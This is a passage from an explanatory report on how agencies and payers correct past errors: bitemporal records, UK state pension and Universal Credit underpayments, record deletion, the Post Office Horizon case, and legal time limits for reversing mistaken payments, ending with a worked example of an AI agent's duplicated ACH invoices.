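| March 2026 | 1 October 2026 | £1,050 | £322.50 |

The newest row gives the agency's current view of March. To find out what the agency believed on any earlier date, a program takes the newest row recorded by that date. On 15 September, the program can subtract £240 from £350 and pay Ben the missing £110.

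The second correction is easier to get wrong. A program that compares the new award with the original one would find a difference of £82.50 and pay Ben again, although he has already received the £110. The right calculation is

amount due = latest award − all payments already made for that month

or £322.50 − (£240 + £110) = −£27.50, so the agency has now overpaid him by £27.50. The payments have to come from a separate ledger, because the table shows only what the agency thought Ben should receive, and a bank transfer can fail. The SQL standard, which defines the most common database language, has covered both kinds of date since 2011, but many government systems are much older than that.

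### Old rules, old code and the cost of keeping them

A program that has kept the right facts will still miscalculate if it applies the wrong year's rules to them. This happened with the UK state pension, according to a freedom-of-information reply from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which the pensions consultancy LCP published in *DWP reveal new 'catalogue of blunders' on state pensions* (2022). Some people who had reached pension age before April 2016 inherited part of the pension of a partner who came under the new rules introduced that month. The software increased the inherited amounts under the new rules instead of the old ones.

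The reply also listed an incorrect rate for 2010–11, when the system had a maximum of £157.74 for one part of the pension instead of £158.83. To repair an error like this years later, an agency needs the correct rate to recalculate and the incorrect one to find the people affected.

A copy of the old program is not always enough to recalculate a past decision correctly. If the mistake was in the code, the old version will repeat it, while the current version may apply rules that did not exist at the time. Storing rules and rates as dated data outside the program is safer, because corrected code can then recalculate a March decision using the rules and facts that applied in March. The old version is still useful for showing how the agency reached a decision and which other decisions contain the same fault.

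Changing one month can also affect the months after it. If the agency carried a debt or balance forward from March, it has to recalculate every month since. In the forum thread *Correction of UC journal records*, an adviser described a Universal Credit claimant whose successful appeal moved the start date of the claim. This shifted the monthly periods used to calculate payments, and wages and childcare costs already on the account changed or disappeared.

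Storage is cheap by comparison. If an agency saves two kilobytes a month about each of ten million claimants, it adds 240 gigabytes a year. Basic cloud storage typically costs two or three US cents per gigabyte per month, so keeping one year's records costs less than $100 a year. If half the records are later revised, the extra rows add 50% to that. A fast database with several backup copies could cost 20 times as much and still be a negligible expense for a benefit agency.

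The programming is the larger burden. Every program that reads the table must select the right version, and one that doesn't may count Ben's March wages three times. Adding a history to a system designed without one is harder still, and it cannot recover values the system has already overwritten.

### Universal Credit's earnings feed and its overwritten statements

Universal Credit gets most of its information about wages automatically. Employers report wages to HMRC, and DWP receives these reports through a feed called Real Time Information (RTI). CPAG's *You reap what you code* explains that the benefit is only partly digital and that officials still make many decisions themselves.

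A claimant who thinks the feed is wrong can dispute the figures, and DWP then investigates. In *RTI dispute (and subsequent appeal rights)*, another forum discussion, an adviser had a client whose earnings figures had been wrong for several years because nobody had deducted pension contributions. The adviser read the regulations as allowing one dispute about all the affected months and, if that failed, requiring DWP to make a decision that the client could appeal. Nobody in the discussion mentioned a limit on how far back a dispute could go, but this is only an adviser's reading of the law.

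The dispute process can use up the time claimants have to seek a revision. The discussion quotes an older CPAG report, which found that DWP refused to change awards until the process was over, even when claimants had documents showing that the figures were wrong. DWP replied that the documents often lacked detail, and that an official could rely on a claimant's payslips if the employer never responded. CPAG thinks claimants can ask for a formal reconsideration during the dispute. Those who wait for the outcome risk missing the 13-month limit for an ordinary revision.

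Western (2025), a junior minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Universal Credit* that DWP's reviews of claims correct both overpayments and underpayments retrospectively. But the software seems unable to make some corrections. In *Correction of UC journal records*, an adviser reported that DWP had accepted that its system had repeatedly mishandled a client's self-employed earnings, yet DWP appeared to have no effective way to produce the right payment for each past month.

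According to the same discussion, DWP agreed in 2017 with the complaint that revised monthly statements leave no trace of the earlier figures. It said it planned to improve the statements but gave no date. In a later freedom-of-information reply, it said claimants who wanted more information could make a subject access request, a formal demand for the personal data an organisation holds about them.

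In one case described by an adviser, the software reduced a woman's Universal Credit for five months because of another benefit that she wasn't receiving, and staff refunded her by hand each time. In November 2020, DWP told her that she had been overpaid by about £1,300. She happened to have saved her original award notices, and the ones DWP now produced for those months didn't match them. DWP reduced the supposed debt to £700, then raised it to £2,400, and finally accepted that it had underpaid her by nearly £500.

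The new figures can mislead staff too. Another adviser's client was due an extra amount for carers, which she said she had never received. The amount appeared on the payments screen, so DWP insisted that it had paid her. In *Online decision notices*, an adviser trying to get a missing payment found that the official on the phone could also see only the revised decisions.

Advisers disagree about whether DWP keeps the original statements. One obtained them through a subject access request and could follow several rounds of changes, but another said such requests did not produce them. A third needed months to work back through a single account. If DWP does keep the originals, it could solve much of the problem by displaying them, without redesigning its database.

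It may have begun to do this. CPAG's *Getting claim information and statements from your online universal credit account* (2024) includes a screenshot of a "timeline of payment changes", which suggests that claimants can now see at least some revisions. But they may not be able to see very far back. According to the housing charity Shelter's *Check the claimants UC statements* (updated September 2025), the online account shows statements for the last six months. Anna, whose benefit was wrong for 30 months, would find only the last six of her incorrect payments there.

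### The Pension Strategy Computer System

DWP's Pension Strategy Computer System was introduced in 1987 to pay the state pension. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, called it robust and stable in *The pension service* (2013). Together with related systems, it paid 12.8 million people a total of £1.6 billion a week on time, but it was much less suited to correcting old payments.

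The auditor found that the system kept no history of changes to individual fields. If someone altered a pensioner's bank details, there was no record of when or why. Each case had an electronic notepad, but in some long-running cases it was full, and staff had to keep a printed log to make space for new notes. Staff also had to calculate some payments by hand if the payments were more than a year late. The system could therefore correct those payments automatically for only a year, even if the law allowed longer.

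Another limit came from the size of a data field. People who start drawing their state pension late receive an extra amount called a deferral increment. In the reply that LCP published, DWP said the system could not hold an increment above £99.99. The very small number of people who were due more received only the excess over that limit. On this description, someone entitled to £105 would have got £5.01, while someone entitled to £99 would have got the full amount. According to Witherden's *6 state pension errors uncovered*, DWP told the consumer group Which? that people affected by the smaller errors in the reply should be paid automatically.

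In a much more common fault, the system miscalculated the annual increases to Graduated Retirement Benefit, a small addition to the pension based on contributions made between 1961 and 1975. According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2022*, the fault led to overpayments in 17 of every 100 state pension cases and underpayments in 23. All the errors were below 10p a week, and 98% were 1p or 2p.

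The BBC's *Pensions*, a June 2022 news report, says officials are understood to have known about the errors since the 1990s. In 2002, DWP decided not to correct them until it had a new computer system, because the existing one was complex and the effect on each person was minimal. DWP planned to shut the old system down in 2020, but it was still running in 2022, when the department told the BBC it was investigating possible remedies.

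DWP first recorded these errors in its reviews in 2022, but left them out of its main figure for the share of pensions underpaid, which was 11 in 100. It argued that including so many tiny errors would mislead readers. That is reasonable for a statistic about money, but a 10p threshold would also hide a new software fault that affected millions of people by a few pence each.

### Technical limits and decisions not to pay

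A correction is technically impossible only if the facts, rules or payment records it requires no longer exist and nobody can reconstruct them. Otherwise, the obstacle is the cost of making the correction. An organisation may blame the computer in both cases, so it helps to ask what is missing and how much it would cost to work around it.

The Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered such a claim in the 2020 *Johnson* case. The claimants' employers paid wages early when payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, so Universal Credit sometimes counted two monthly wages in one period. DWP argued that fixing this would require rebuilding the computer system completely, with long delays and costs to taxpayers. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the legal reform charity JUSTICE, the court did not accept this and ruled that DWP's failure to solve the problem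 was irrational. Lady Justice Rose acknowledged that the program must be complex, but noted that DWP had already modified it many times. DWP later changed the regulations so that it could correct such cases when claimants reported them.

Judges cannot easily check an estimate of programming costs, and a small change in an old system can be expensive. The National Audit Office found that even minor changes to the pension computer took around 18 months. DWP ran 14 systems of the same type, and its benefit systems were so closely connected that modernising one would have meant changing all of them. Civil Service World's *MPs slam DWP for ‘shameful shambles’ of £1bn pensions underpayments* reports that DWP told MPs upgrading the pension computer would be "incredibly complex and very risky". But running newer systems beside the old one meant that staff had to copy information by hand from one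 system to another, according to a later finding by the auditor quoted in Computer Weekly.

Money and priorities also contributed to the delays. The auditor attributed the 18 months to the technology, funding limits and how much change the pension service could handle. Changes required by law came first, then those needed for departmental strategy, and finally requests from the staff who used the system. DWP's annual spending on improving the pension computer fell from £3.5 million in 2009–10 to a forecast £0.2 million in 2012–13, while it concentrated on building Universal Credit.

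The 2002 decision on Graduated Retirement Benefit looks like a choice of this kind. The argument for it is that correcting the errors by hand would have been poor value. An underpayment of 2p a week comes to £1.04 a year, and the auditor put the direct cost of processing one change to a state pension at £12.53 in 2011–12. The money owed would take about 12 years to exceed that cost. The system might also have miscalculated the pension again at the next annual increase, so only a change to the program would have lasted.

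The case for changing the program is stronger. If 23% of 12.8 million pensioners lose 1p or 2p a week, together they lose between about £1.5 million and £3 million a year, or roughly £30 million to £60 million over 20 years. The net loss would be smaller because some people gained in other years. The estimate leaves out the effect on other benefits. In Pensions Expert, the former pensions minister Steve Webb pointed out that an overpayment of just 5p a week could put someone over the income limit for pension credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners. That person could then lose related help, such as cold weather payments.

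## Evidence deleted before the error is found

DWP can correct an official error in a state pension however old it is, but only while somebody can still show what the person should have received. That may be impossible because an organisation has destroyed the data, refuses to give the affected person access to it, or has kept the figures without the information needed to interpret them. Nobody can restore destroyed data, but an organisation can change its access rules, and another source can sometimes supply the missing context.

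### How the state pension underpayments arose

Under the rules for people who claimed their state pension before April 2016, someone with few National Insurance contributions could often receive more through their spouse's contributions. Widows and widowers could inherit part of their partner's pension, and some people were due an increase at 80. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) failed to pay many of these amounts. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021), DWP estimated that it had underpaid 134,000 people and would have to pay £1,053 million to those it could trace.

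| Who was underpaid | Estimated number | Estimated arrears to be paid |
|---|---|---|
| People due more through a spouse's or civil partner's contributions | 53,000 | £339 million |
| Widows and widowers due an inherited pension | 44,000 | £568 million |
| People due an increase at 80 | 37,000 | £146 million |

The auditor called these estimates highly uncertain. The earliest underpayment DWP had found dated from 1985, and the amounts ranged from 1p to £128,448.37. About 90% of the people who claim these types of pension are women.

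These errors came from manual casework, whereas the unlawful cancellations in Australia came from one wrong rule in a program. The pension computer did not make the increases automatically. A caseworker who saw that a pension might rise later, for example when a woman's husband reached pension age, had to set a reminder by hand, and someone had to act on it when the date came. Staff sometimes did neither, and DWP gave new claims priority over reminders about existing ones. Caseworkers who did act on a reminder had to check at least three computer systems and apply rules that only a small group of specialists fully understood. These caseworkers found the instructions difficult and lacked training on complex cases. After DWP moved the work to a few national centres, different teams handled different parts of a case and nobody was responsible for the whole award. The National Audit Office attributed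 the underpayments to repeated human error, but thought some error almost inevitable with such complex rules and so much manual work.

DWP's checks did not reveal the problem either. From 2009, quality checks covered recent events, such as a change of address, instead of the accuracy of the whole payment. DWP also measured fraud and error by sampling, but the underpayments in any one year were too small to show up in the samples. From January 2020, the former pensions minister Steve Webb and the journalist Tanya Jefferies gave DWP examples of underpaid women. DWP began to look into a possible error in April and confirmed it in August, after scanning its whole system. The oldest cases had gone undetected for about 35 years.

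### The correction exercise

At first, DWP reviewed only the cases of people who contacted it, and paid a total of £14 million to about 2,000 of them. In January 2021 it began a systematic review of everyone at risk, which it expected to involve about 400,000 cases. The National Audit Office reports that DWP first expected this to take more than six years. After ministers decided to recruit more staff, DWP planned to increase the team from 184 in March 2021 to 544 by the end of January 2022, and to finish by the end of 2023. It put the staff cost at £24.3 million, which is about £61 per case and just over 2% of the expected arrears.

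By 5 September 2021, DWP had reviewed 72,780 cases and paid arrears averaging about £7,600 in 11% of them. The reviewers used the same rules and largely the same manual methods that had led to the underpayments, and the auditor found that they had made new mistakes between January and June. DWP may also have wrongly told some pensioners who asked about their payments that the amounts were correct, which would have given them little reason to ask again. DWP strengthened its checks, but the auditor expected some errors to remain, especially in complex cases.

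DWP has since completed the exercise. *State pension errors and underpayments* (2019, since updated), a guide by the consumer group Which?, puts the average payment at over £11,700 for widowed people, about £5,500 for married women and about £2,200 for the over-80s. In October 2025 a DWP spokesperson said that over 900,000 records had been reviewed and over £900 million awarded "so far", according to The Independent's *State pension errors ‘could be virtually impossible to fix if records deleted’*. Because of that "so far", the totals may include other pension corrections that were still under way.

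### Pensioners who died before the review

The estimate of 134,000 leaves out an unknown number of people. DWP normally deletes a pensioner's record four years after the pensioner's death or, for a married person, four years after the spouse has died too. The National Audit Office found that DWP therefore does not know how many dead pensioners it underpaid. If DWP underpaid a widow from 1985 until her death in 1998, it would normally have deleted her record in 2002, 18 years before it started looking for such cases.

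The estimate does include more than 15,000 underpaid people whom DWP did not expect to be able to trace or pay, directly or through their next of kin. This is a separate problem from having no record of the error. In August 2021 DWP still had no approved plan for tracing the estates of people who had died.

The rule protects living pensioners well because the four years start at death, so DWP still has their records however old the mistake is. But heirs have only a few years to discover an error that the pensioner may not have noticed in decades.

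DWP stopped deleting records when the review began, and in April 2025 a minister told Parliament that the pause was still in place (Bell, 2025, *State Retirement Pensions*). But relatives had asked about some 2,500 dead pensioners for whom the pension computer no longer held a record. DWP might still be able to review such a case if the family could supply old letters from the department and supporting bank statements. Some relatives who had waited years for an answer received letters saying that DWP had ended its investigation (Laleye, 2025, *State pension warning*). The 2,500 cases include only pensioners whose relatives asked, so they don't show how many underpaid pensioners DWP has no record of.

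It is not clear which records the pause saved. Bell said that DWP would have deleted the records of customers who died before 16 January 2021. But with a four-year retention period, a pause in January 2021 should have saved the records of people who died from January 2017 onwards. On this basis, LCP's *Millions of pension records ‘set to be deleted’* estimates that about 2 million records from 2017 to 2020 would be at risk if deletion resumed. Bell may have confused the date of death with the date on which a record was due for deletion. If he did not, DWP has already deleted most of those 2 million records. DWP said in its reply to Webb's freedom-of-information request that it would reapply the retention policy once the pause ended, but The Independent reports that DWP has not decided when that will be.

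HMRC's National Insurance records could fill some of the gaps. An MP asked whether HMRC would give bereaved families these records, or old tax records showing pension payments. Murray (2025), in *State Retirement Pensions*, replied that HMRC's duty of confidentiality allowed this only in certain circumstances set by law. A family that HMRC refuses is in much the same position as one whose evidence no longer exists, although Parliament could change the law on access. HMRC could also check the record for DWP without showing it to the family.

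### Home Responsibilities Protection

Another large correction depends partly on the same pension records. MoneyWeek's *Millions of state pension records 'set to be deleted'* explains that Home Responsibilities Protection (HRP) protected the state pensions of parents and carers until National Insurance credits replaced it in 2010. HRP was missing from many people's National Insurance records, and DWP estimated that 194,000 people, mostly women, had lost pension as a result.

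These records exist, but they don't show why a gap occurred. A woman may have been caring for children and should have had HRP, or she may simply not have qualified that year. HMRC therefore had to contact people individually. Maynard (2024), in *State Retirement Pensions*, told Parliament that the correction started with letters HMRC sent in late 2023. Recipients may have had to remember what they were doing more than 40 years earlier. The woman in the Upper Tribunal case, for example, had been missing credits since 1981.

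When DWP made its estimate, 43,000 of the 194,000 people had died. They had lost £127 million, about £2,950 each, and those still alive were due about £1 billion, according to mallowstreet's *Webb asks DWP to wait with deleting state pension records*. Webb asked DWP to keep the old pension records for as long as anyone might need them to correct these errors.

DWP will find it hard to say how long that is. In October 2025, in a second answer under the same title, Bell told Parliament that DWP had no figures for the average time it took to process corrections to underpaid pensions, and that producing them would cost too much. Without those figures, DWP cannot work out when it would be safe to start deleting again.

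### What post office branches could see

In the Post Office case, people lost access to the evidence while the data still existed. Horizon is the computer system in which British post office branches record their sales and cash. Subpostmasters, the independent contractors who run most branches, had to cover any shortfall caused by their assistants or by their own carelessness or error. Thousands of them repaid shortfalls shown in Horizon, and in 2019 a High Court judge upheld their complaints about errors in the system.

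Branch staff could look up Horizon's reports for 42 days. This rose to 60 days when the Post Office introduced a new version in 2010. Fujitsu, which supplied the system, kept the financial data for seven years and then destroyed it. These periods come from *Initial Complaint Review and Mediation Scheme* (2014), the first part of a report by Second Sight, the investigators the Post Office had appointed at MPs' request.

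The shorter limit mattered because the Post Office could charge a branch for an old mistake by issuing a "transaction correction". If the correction came 50 days after the transaction, a subpostmaster using the old version had lost access to the reports eight days earlier. The second part of the report (Second Sight, 2015) concluded that a subpostmaster in this position might have no practical choice but to accept the charge. Subpostmasters said that the Post Office often refused requests for more data because of the cost.

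The Post Office replied that branches were responsible for keeping their own records, typically for two years, and that these records should be enough when combined with the information it sent with each correction. But the printed records were rolls of paper 8 cm wide, which were difficult to search. For card payments, Horizon gave the branch only a daily total, so a subpostmaster could not look for a single payment entered as £500 instead of £50. The Post Office denied suspended subpostmasters access to their branches. Subpostmasters said that in many cases its investigators also took their papers, including diaries in which they had noted problems with the system. Second Sight could not verify all of these accounts, which come from 150 applicants to a mediation scheme.

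Subpostmasters also had little time to find the cause of a shortfall. They had once been able to leave it in a branch suspense account, which holds unexplained sums, beyond the end of the monthly trading period, but the Post Office removed that option. At the end of the month, subpostmasters had to pay a shortfall of less than £150 themselves. They could transfer a larger one to a central account and either pay it off or dispute it. A dispute suspended the debt while the Post Office investigated. But the contract also made subpostmasters liable for losses discovered after they had left, when they no longer had access to Horizon.

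The Post Office gave itself longer to resolve unexplained sums that were in its favour. When its records did not match those of a business partner, such as a bank, it wrote off unexplained debits but kept unexplained credits open. After three years, it could move those credits into its profits, and it moved more than £100,000 in each of the financial years 2012, 2013 and 2014. Second Sight wanted to know whether some of that money had come from subpostmasters who had paid for shortfalls that were not real. The Post Office had not provided a breakdown by the time it ended the firm's contract, so the investigators could not tell.

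Some of the surviving data was hard to interpret. When Horizon itself reversed an unfinished transaction, the record could identify the user who had entered the transaction. In 2013 a Post Office fraud analyst warned that staff could not clearly see what had happened from the available data, so it could be misinterpreted when they used it in prosecutions. When Second Sight's investigators asked about events from ten years before, the Post Office often explained how the current system worked. Second Sight gave such answers little or no weight as evidence.

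### The case for deleting old records

Old records can also harm people. Benefit files contain bank details, medical information and family histories, which can be stolen or leaked for as long as the files exist. An agency can also use old data against people, as Australia did when it questioned welfare payments from years earlier. For such reasons, UK and EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, a principle called storage limitation.

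The principle does not set a number of years. How long an agency needs a record depends on what the record is for. If the law allows DWP to correct its errors at any time, correcting them is arguably one of the record's purposes. That argument could justify keeping everything forever, so it has to be weighed against the risks to the people in the files. The privacy argument is weaker for dead pensioners because UK data protection law covers only the living, although a file may also contain details of a surviving spouse or child.

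Sometimes an agency could keep useful information without keeping anyone's personal data. An MP asked DWP how much it had spent in each of the previous ten years on pensions paid to people after their death. In *State Retirement Pensions*, Western (2024) answered that DWP could provide only five years of figures because it had archived data under the EU's data protection regulation. An annual total identifies nobody, so DWP could have saved one each year before it archived the individual payment records.

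Saving on storage is a poor reason to delete records, because storage is cheap. An agency would spend far more on protecting the records, keeping them readable and answering requests for them than on storing them.

### Stopping deletion when an error is suspected

An organisation can keep its normal retention period but stop deleting the relevant records once someone suspects a fault. Lawyers call this a litigation hold when the records may be needed in court. A hold does not affect most people's privacy, but it cannot recover records already deleted, so it has to start early. Second Sight found that until shortly before its 2015 report, the Post Office did not appear to have such a procedure.

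DWP began exploring the pension errors in April 2020 but did not pause deletion until January 2021. About 500,000 people over pension age die each year. If DWP deleted records at the same rate, it destroyed around 375,000 in those nine months. It had underpaid about 0.9% of living pensioners under the old rules. If that percentage also applied to the deleted records, more than 3,000 of them belonged to underpaid people, and DWP could have kept those records by pausing deletion in April. This estimate is rough, but a pause is such a small burden that a credible suspicion seems a better trigger than a confirmed fault. An organisation that denies there is a fault will not order a pause on its own, so an auditor, ombudsman or court may need the power to impose one.

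### Keeping a smaller record for longer

An agency could also delete most of a file but keep the facts, rules and payments it needs to repeat a calculation. For a pension, these might be dates of birth and marriage, contribution years, the amounts paid and a link to the spouse's record. The agency could delete letters, telephone notes and bank details. A thief could then steal less data, and the agency could still search for errors after the normal retention period.

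Deciding in advance which facts to keep is difficult. If a program ignores a fact because its designers misunderstood the law, they may also leave that fact out of the smaller record. In Anna's case, recalculating from a record that contained only the rent the program had used would produce the same wrong award. It would be safer to keep every fact that the law makes relevant, whether or not the program used it. Even then, a later court ruling may make some other fact relevant.

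### Paying without complete proof

When the evidence is gone, an organisation can still pay people on the basis of assumptions. The Post Office had to do this because it had no complete record of what subpostmasters had paid it. Computer Weekly's *Post Office can’t access records of all money paid to it* reports that its chief executive told MPs that records from before 2005 were extremely difficult to obtain and later ones were incomplete. The payments were also harder to identify because they had gone into a general suspense account. The Post Office told the independent compensation panel to take the missing evidence into account, since people could not prove their losses. A group of 555 subpostmasters who had sued the Post Office had paid for their own detailed analysis, which found that they had repaid £8.5 million.

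Whether an assumption in the claimant's favour is reasonable depends on how common the error was. Most subpostmasters who applied for compensation had probably paid something. But DWP found arrears in only 11% of the pension cases it had reviewed by September 2021. If it assumed that everyone in a similar group without records had been underpaid, nearly nine in ten payments would go to estates that were owed nothing.

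DWP could instead pay each estate the average loss across the whole group, which would be 11% of £7,600, or about £830. The total would be roughly right if the missing cases resembled the reviewed ones, but almost every payment would be wrong. Estates that were owed money would receive about a ninth of it on average, and the others would receive about £830 they were not owed.

A small amount of evidence can give a much more accurate estimate than an average. A family's bank statement from after an increase was due may show whether DWP was paying the increase. If it wasn't, staff could assume that DWP made the same mistake in all the other months and work out the arrears from the rates in force at the time. In some cases they would also need the spouse's National Insurance record, which HMRC may still have.

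Under a relaxed standard of proof, some people will receive money they are not owed, which taxpayers may have to fund, but a strict standard leaves the whole loss with people who had no say in how long the organisation kept its records. The organisation is better placed to bear the uncertainty, even if it deleted the records lawfully, because it chose the retention period and could have kept a smaller record instead. It should publish the assumptions it uses so that people with the same missing evidence are treated alike and can challenge an assumption that does not fit their case.

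## How long a mistaken payment can be reversed

An agency that underpays someone still has the money and can pay the rest later. A payer who sends too much, or pays the wrong person, has to get the money back from the recipient. Some payment systems let the payer reverse a mistake for a few days, while others don't allow reversals.

### How a payment becomes final

A payment between banks begins when the payer authorises it by instructing their bank, for example in an app. In clearing, the banks exchange the details and work out how much each owes. In settlement, money moves between the banks, often through their accounts at a central bank. Finality is the point after which that transfer can't be reversed, so any correction has to be a new payment in the opposite direction.

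Payment systems make transfers final after a set point because recipients rely on the money. A supplier that receives £10,000 on Monday may use it to pay staff on Tuesday. If the payer's bank could cancel the transfer on Wednesday, the supplier might have nothing left to return, and its own bank could bear the loss. Finality also means that when a bank fails, nobody has to reverse the payments it has already settled.

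Payments through FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, become final within seconds. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022), settlement is final once the service records the debit and credit or notifies the recipient's bank, whichever happens first. A bank that sent money by mistake can request its return, but the Reserve Bank only has to forward the request.

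A reversal takes the money back out of the recipient's account through the payment system. If that is no longer possible, the payer may still have a right to a refund from their own bank, which may then have to bear the loss, or a claim against the recipient. A claim against the recipient depends on the general law on mistaken payments and may end in court, but its time limit can be much longer than the limit for a reversal or refund. In England, for example, the payer normally has six years from when they discovered the mistake, or could reasonably have discovered it.

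A bank may have to refund a customer for a payment that the bank itself cannot reverse. eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022) gives the example of a consumer who reports an unauthorised FedNow payment in time. The bank must give the consumer any refund that consumer law requires, even if it has no right to recover the money through FedNow.

### Current time limits

The US rows below cover cards, FedNow and the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that carries wages and bill payments in batches. Regulation E protects consumers who pay electronically from a bank account. SEPA is the common area for euro payments, where a company can collect money from a customer's account by direct debit. A chargeback reverses a card payment by taking the money back from the merchant's bank under the card network's own rules.

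| Payment and remedy | Time limit | What starts the clock | What the payer may still have afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH payment, reversal | 5 banking days | Settlement of the mistaken payment | A request for return, which the recipient's bank can refuse; a claim against the recipient |
| US consumer bank account, error claim under Regulation E | 60 days | The bank sends the first statement showing the error | A cap on losses from unauthorised payments made before the deadline |
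| US credit card, billing-error claim | 60 days | The card issuer sends the first statement showing the error | A chargeback, if its own limit has not passed; a claim against the merchant |
| Visa or Mastercard, chargeback | 120 days for most disputes | Usually the transaction or the expected delivery date | A claim against the merchant |
| SEPA direct debit that a consumer authorised, refund | 8 weeks | The debit | A claim against the company that collected the money |
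| EU payment that was unauthorised or that the bank carried out incorrectly, refund | 13 months, and without undue delay once the payer knows | The debit; for undue delay, the payer's knowledge | A claim against the recipient |
| FedNow payment | No right of reversal | Not applicable | A request for return; any consumer refund right; a claim against the recipient |

*Reversals and Enforcement*, from Nacha, the body that writes the ACH rules, allows reversals of duplicate payments, payments to the wrong recipient or for the wrong amount, some payments made on the wrong date, and certain payments to departing employees. A payer cannot reverse an ACH payment simply because they regret it, and an employer that fails to fund its payroll cannot use a reversal to take the wages back.

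When the time limit starts from the date a statement is sent, the payer has more than that number of days after the payment to dispute it. If someone steals money on 2 January and the bank sends the statement on 5 February, the 60 days end on 6 April, 94 days after the theft. For credit cards, the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, says that if the issuer doesn't send a statement, the 60 days run from when it should have sent it. Once the issuer does send the statement, the customer gets another 60 days to dispute the errors on it.

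Under Regulation E, a customer who misses the 60-day deadline for reporting a theft may still be protected for some of the losses. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, an article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, describes a man who notices on 1 January 2025 that he has lost his card. A thief takes $400 on 2 January, $600 on 6 January and $800 on 10 April. The first two thefts appear on his 5 February statement, but he doesn't tell his bank until 30 April. He bears $500 of the January losses, the most the rules allow for a late report of a lost card, and all $800 of the April loss, because it came more than 60 days after the statement. He recovers $500 of the $1,800. Examiners found that some banks wrongly denied customers who missed the deadline protection for the earlier losses too.

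Under Regulation E, a bank also generally cannot take back a refund after telling the customer it is final, even if the bank learns that the merchant had already refunded the customer.

Customers have one year after notification to object to a debit for a FedNow payment. This helps only if the debit was wrong, for example because nobody had authorised the payment. It does not protect a company whose own software sent an authorised instruction twice.

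### How a payer can lose a refund within 13 months

In the EU, a payer can lose the right to a refund long before the 13-month limit. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (2025) concerned a Frenchman with a gold deposit account at the company Veracash. In March 2017 Veracash sent him a new card, which he says he never received. Someone then made daily withdrawals until May. He submitted a dispute form on 23 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Court of Justice ECJ rules on PSP liability for unauthorised transactions*. This was about two months after the first withdrawal, but two French courts rejected his claim because he had unduly delayed reporting the withdrawals.

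The French Court of Cassation asked the Court of Justice whether that was possible. In August 2025 the Court answered that the two time limits are separate, so a payer who knows about an unauthorised payment and delays reporting it can lose the refund even within 13 months. When a card or similar means of payment was misused, however, the payer loses the refund only if they delayed on purpose or through gross negligence. For a series of withdrawals, they lose only the money that such a delay cost them. The French courts still had to decide whether this applied to the Veracash customer.

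The case arose under an older directive, but Ganado Advocates' *A payment service user's duty to act "without delay" on unauthorised payments* notes that the current one, PSD2, has an equivalent rule. The 13-month limit covers both the time a payer takes to notice a payment and the time they take to report it, while the duty to avoid undue delay covers only the reporting time. The Court reasoned that a 13-month limit alone would do too little to prevent further losses, because a payer who knew about a theft could let it continue.

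The judgment leaves open a difficult question: if a company's software flags a suspicious payment and nobody reads the alert for six weeks, did the company know about the payment from the first day? The case involved a consumer, so the Court did not have to decide this. PSD2 also allows banks and business customers to agree on a time limit other than 13 months, so a company may have less time than a consumer.

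### Santander's duplicates and Citibank's loan payment

On Christmas Day 2021, Santander UK mistakenly paid out £130 million by duplicating 75,000 payments from 2,000 business customers (Harty, 2021, *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*). The average duplicate was about £1,730, and some may have been wages. The duplicates were paid with Santander's own money, so its customers lost no money.

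Santander blamed a scheduling fault that it said it had "quickly identified and rectified", according to RTÉ. By then the money was in accounts at many other banks. Santander asked those banks for help and said it could also approach recipients directly. One of them was reluctant to take back money that a customer had already spent if doing so would overdraw the account. These reports appeared while the recovery was still under way and give no final figure for how much Santander got back.

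Citibank made a much larger mistake in August 2020 while handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest but instead paid off the whole loan, $894 million, which was not due until 2023, Lincoln Daily News reported. Staff had to fill in three fields in the bank's loan software to keep the principal from leaving the bank, but filled in only one. Three people approved the transaction. Citibank noticed the error the next day and asked for the money back.

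Lenders returned about $385 million, but a group of fund managers refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). They argued that Citibank had paid exactly what Revlon owed them. In an opinion on the appeal, Park (2022, *In re*) explains that people who receive money by mistake usually have to return it, but an exception called discharge for value can protect a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a debt.

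In February 2021 a trial judge ruled that this exception let the managers keep the money. The appeal court overturned the ruling in September 2022. It held that the exception did not cover a debt that was not yet due, and that the managers had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment. Citibank therefore had a valid claim, but needed more than two years of litigation to establish it.

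In both cases the bank discovered the error quickly but still had no right to reverse the payments. Recovery depended on the recipients, their banks and the courts. If the loan had already been due, Citibank might have lost the money permanently.

### Two hundred duplicate invoices a day

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay 200 invoices a day through ACH. A fault makes the agent pay every invoice twice, and by the time staff find the fault at the end of the 12th banking day, the company has sent 2,400 duplicates. Assume each duplicate settles on the day the agent sends it.

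A reversal has to reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after settlement. If all the reversals arrive on day 13, they are in time for duplicates that settled on days 8 to 12. The company can therefore try to reverse 1,000 payments, and needs the recipients' consent for the other 1,400. If it takes longer to identify the duplicates, these numbers change:

| Reversals reach the recipients' banks | Duplicates still reversible | Duplicates that need consent |
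|---|---|---|
| Day 12 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Day 13 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Day 15 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Day 18 | 0 | 2,400 |

For each banking day the repair takes, the company loses the chance to reverse another 200 payments. A few hours can also matter. According to training material from the payments association Macha, a reversal is timely if it goes out in the last file distribution at 6:30 am Eastern Time on the sixth banking day. Reversals that the company sends overnight after day 12 might therefore still be in time for the duplicates from day 7.

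If the agent put the duplicates in separate files, the company could reverse whole files at once. The rule text in Nacha's *ACH Risk Management 2023* (2023) would then require the company or its bank to send a reversing file within 24 hours of discovering the mistake, and still within the five days.

Some of the 1,000 reversals will probably fail. Under Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the recipient's bank does not have to process a reversal and may return it if the account has insufficient funds. The company can try again only within the same five days, according to The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021). For duplicates that settled on day 8, the attempt on day 13 is the last one allowed. Because a failed reversal can take two banking days to come back, only the newest duplicates are likely to leave time for a second attempt.

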